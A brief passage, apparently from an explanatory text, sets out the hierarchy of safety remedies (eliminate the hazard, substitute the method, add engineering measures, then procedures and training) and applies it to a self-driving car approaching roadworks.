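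They also rank remedies by how well they usually work. Eliminating the hazard comes first, then replacing the risky method, then engineering measures such as better alarms, and finally procedures and training. For the car at the roadworks, the designer would first ask whether the car could plan a route around them, and only then whether 99 drivers in 100 could steer through them at ten seconds' notice.
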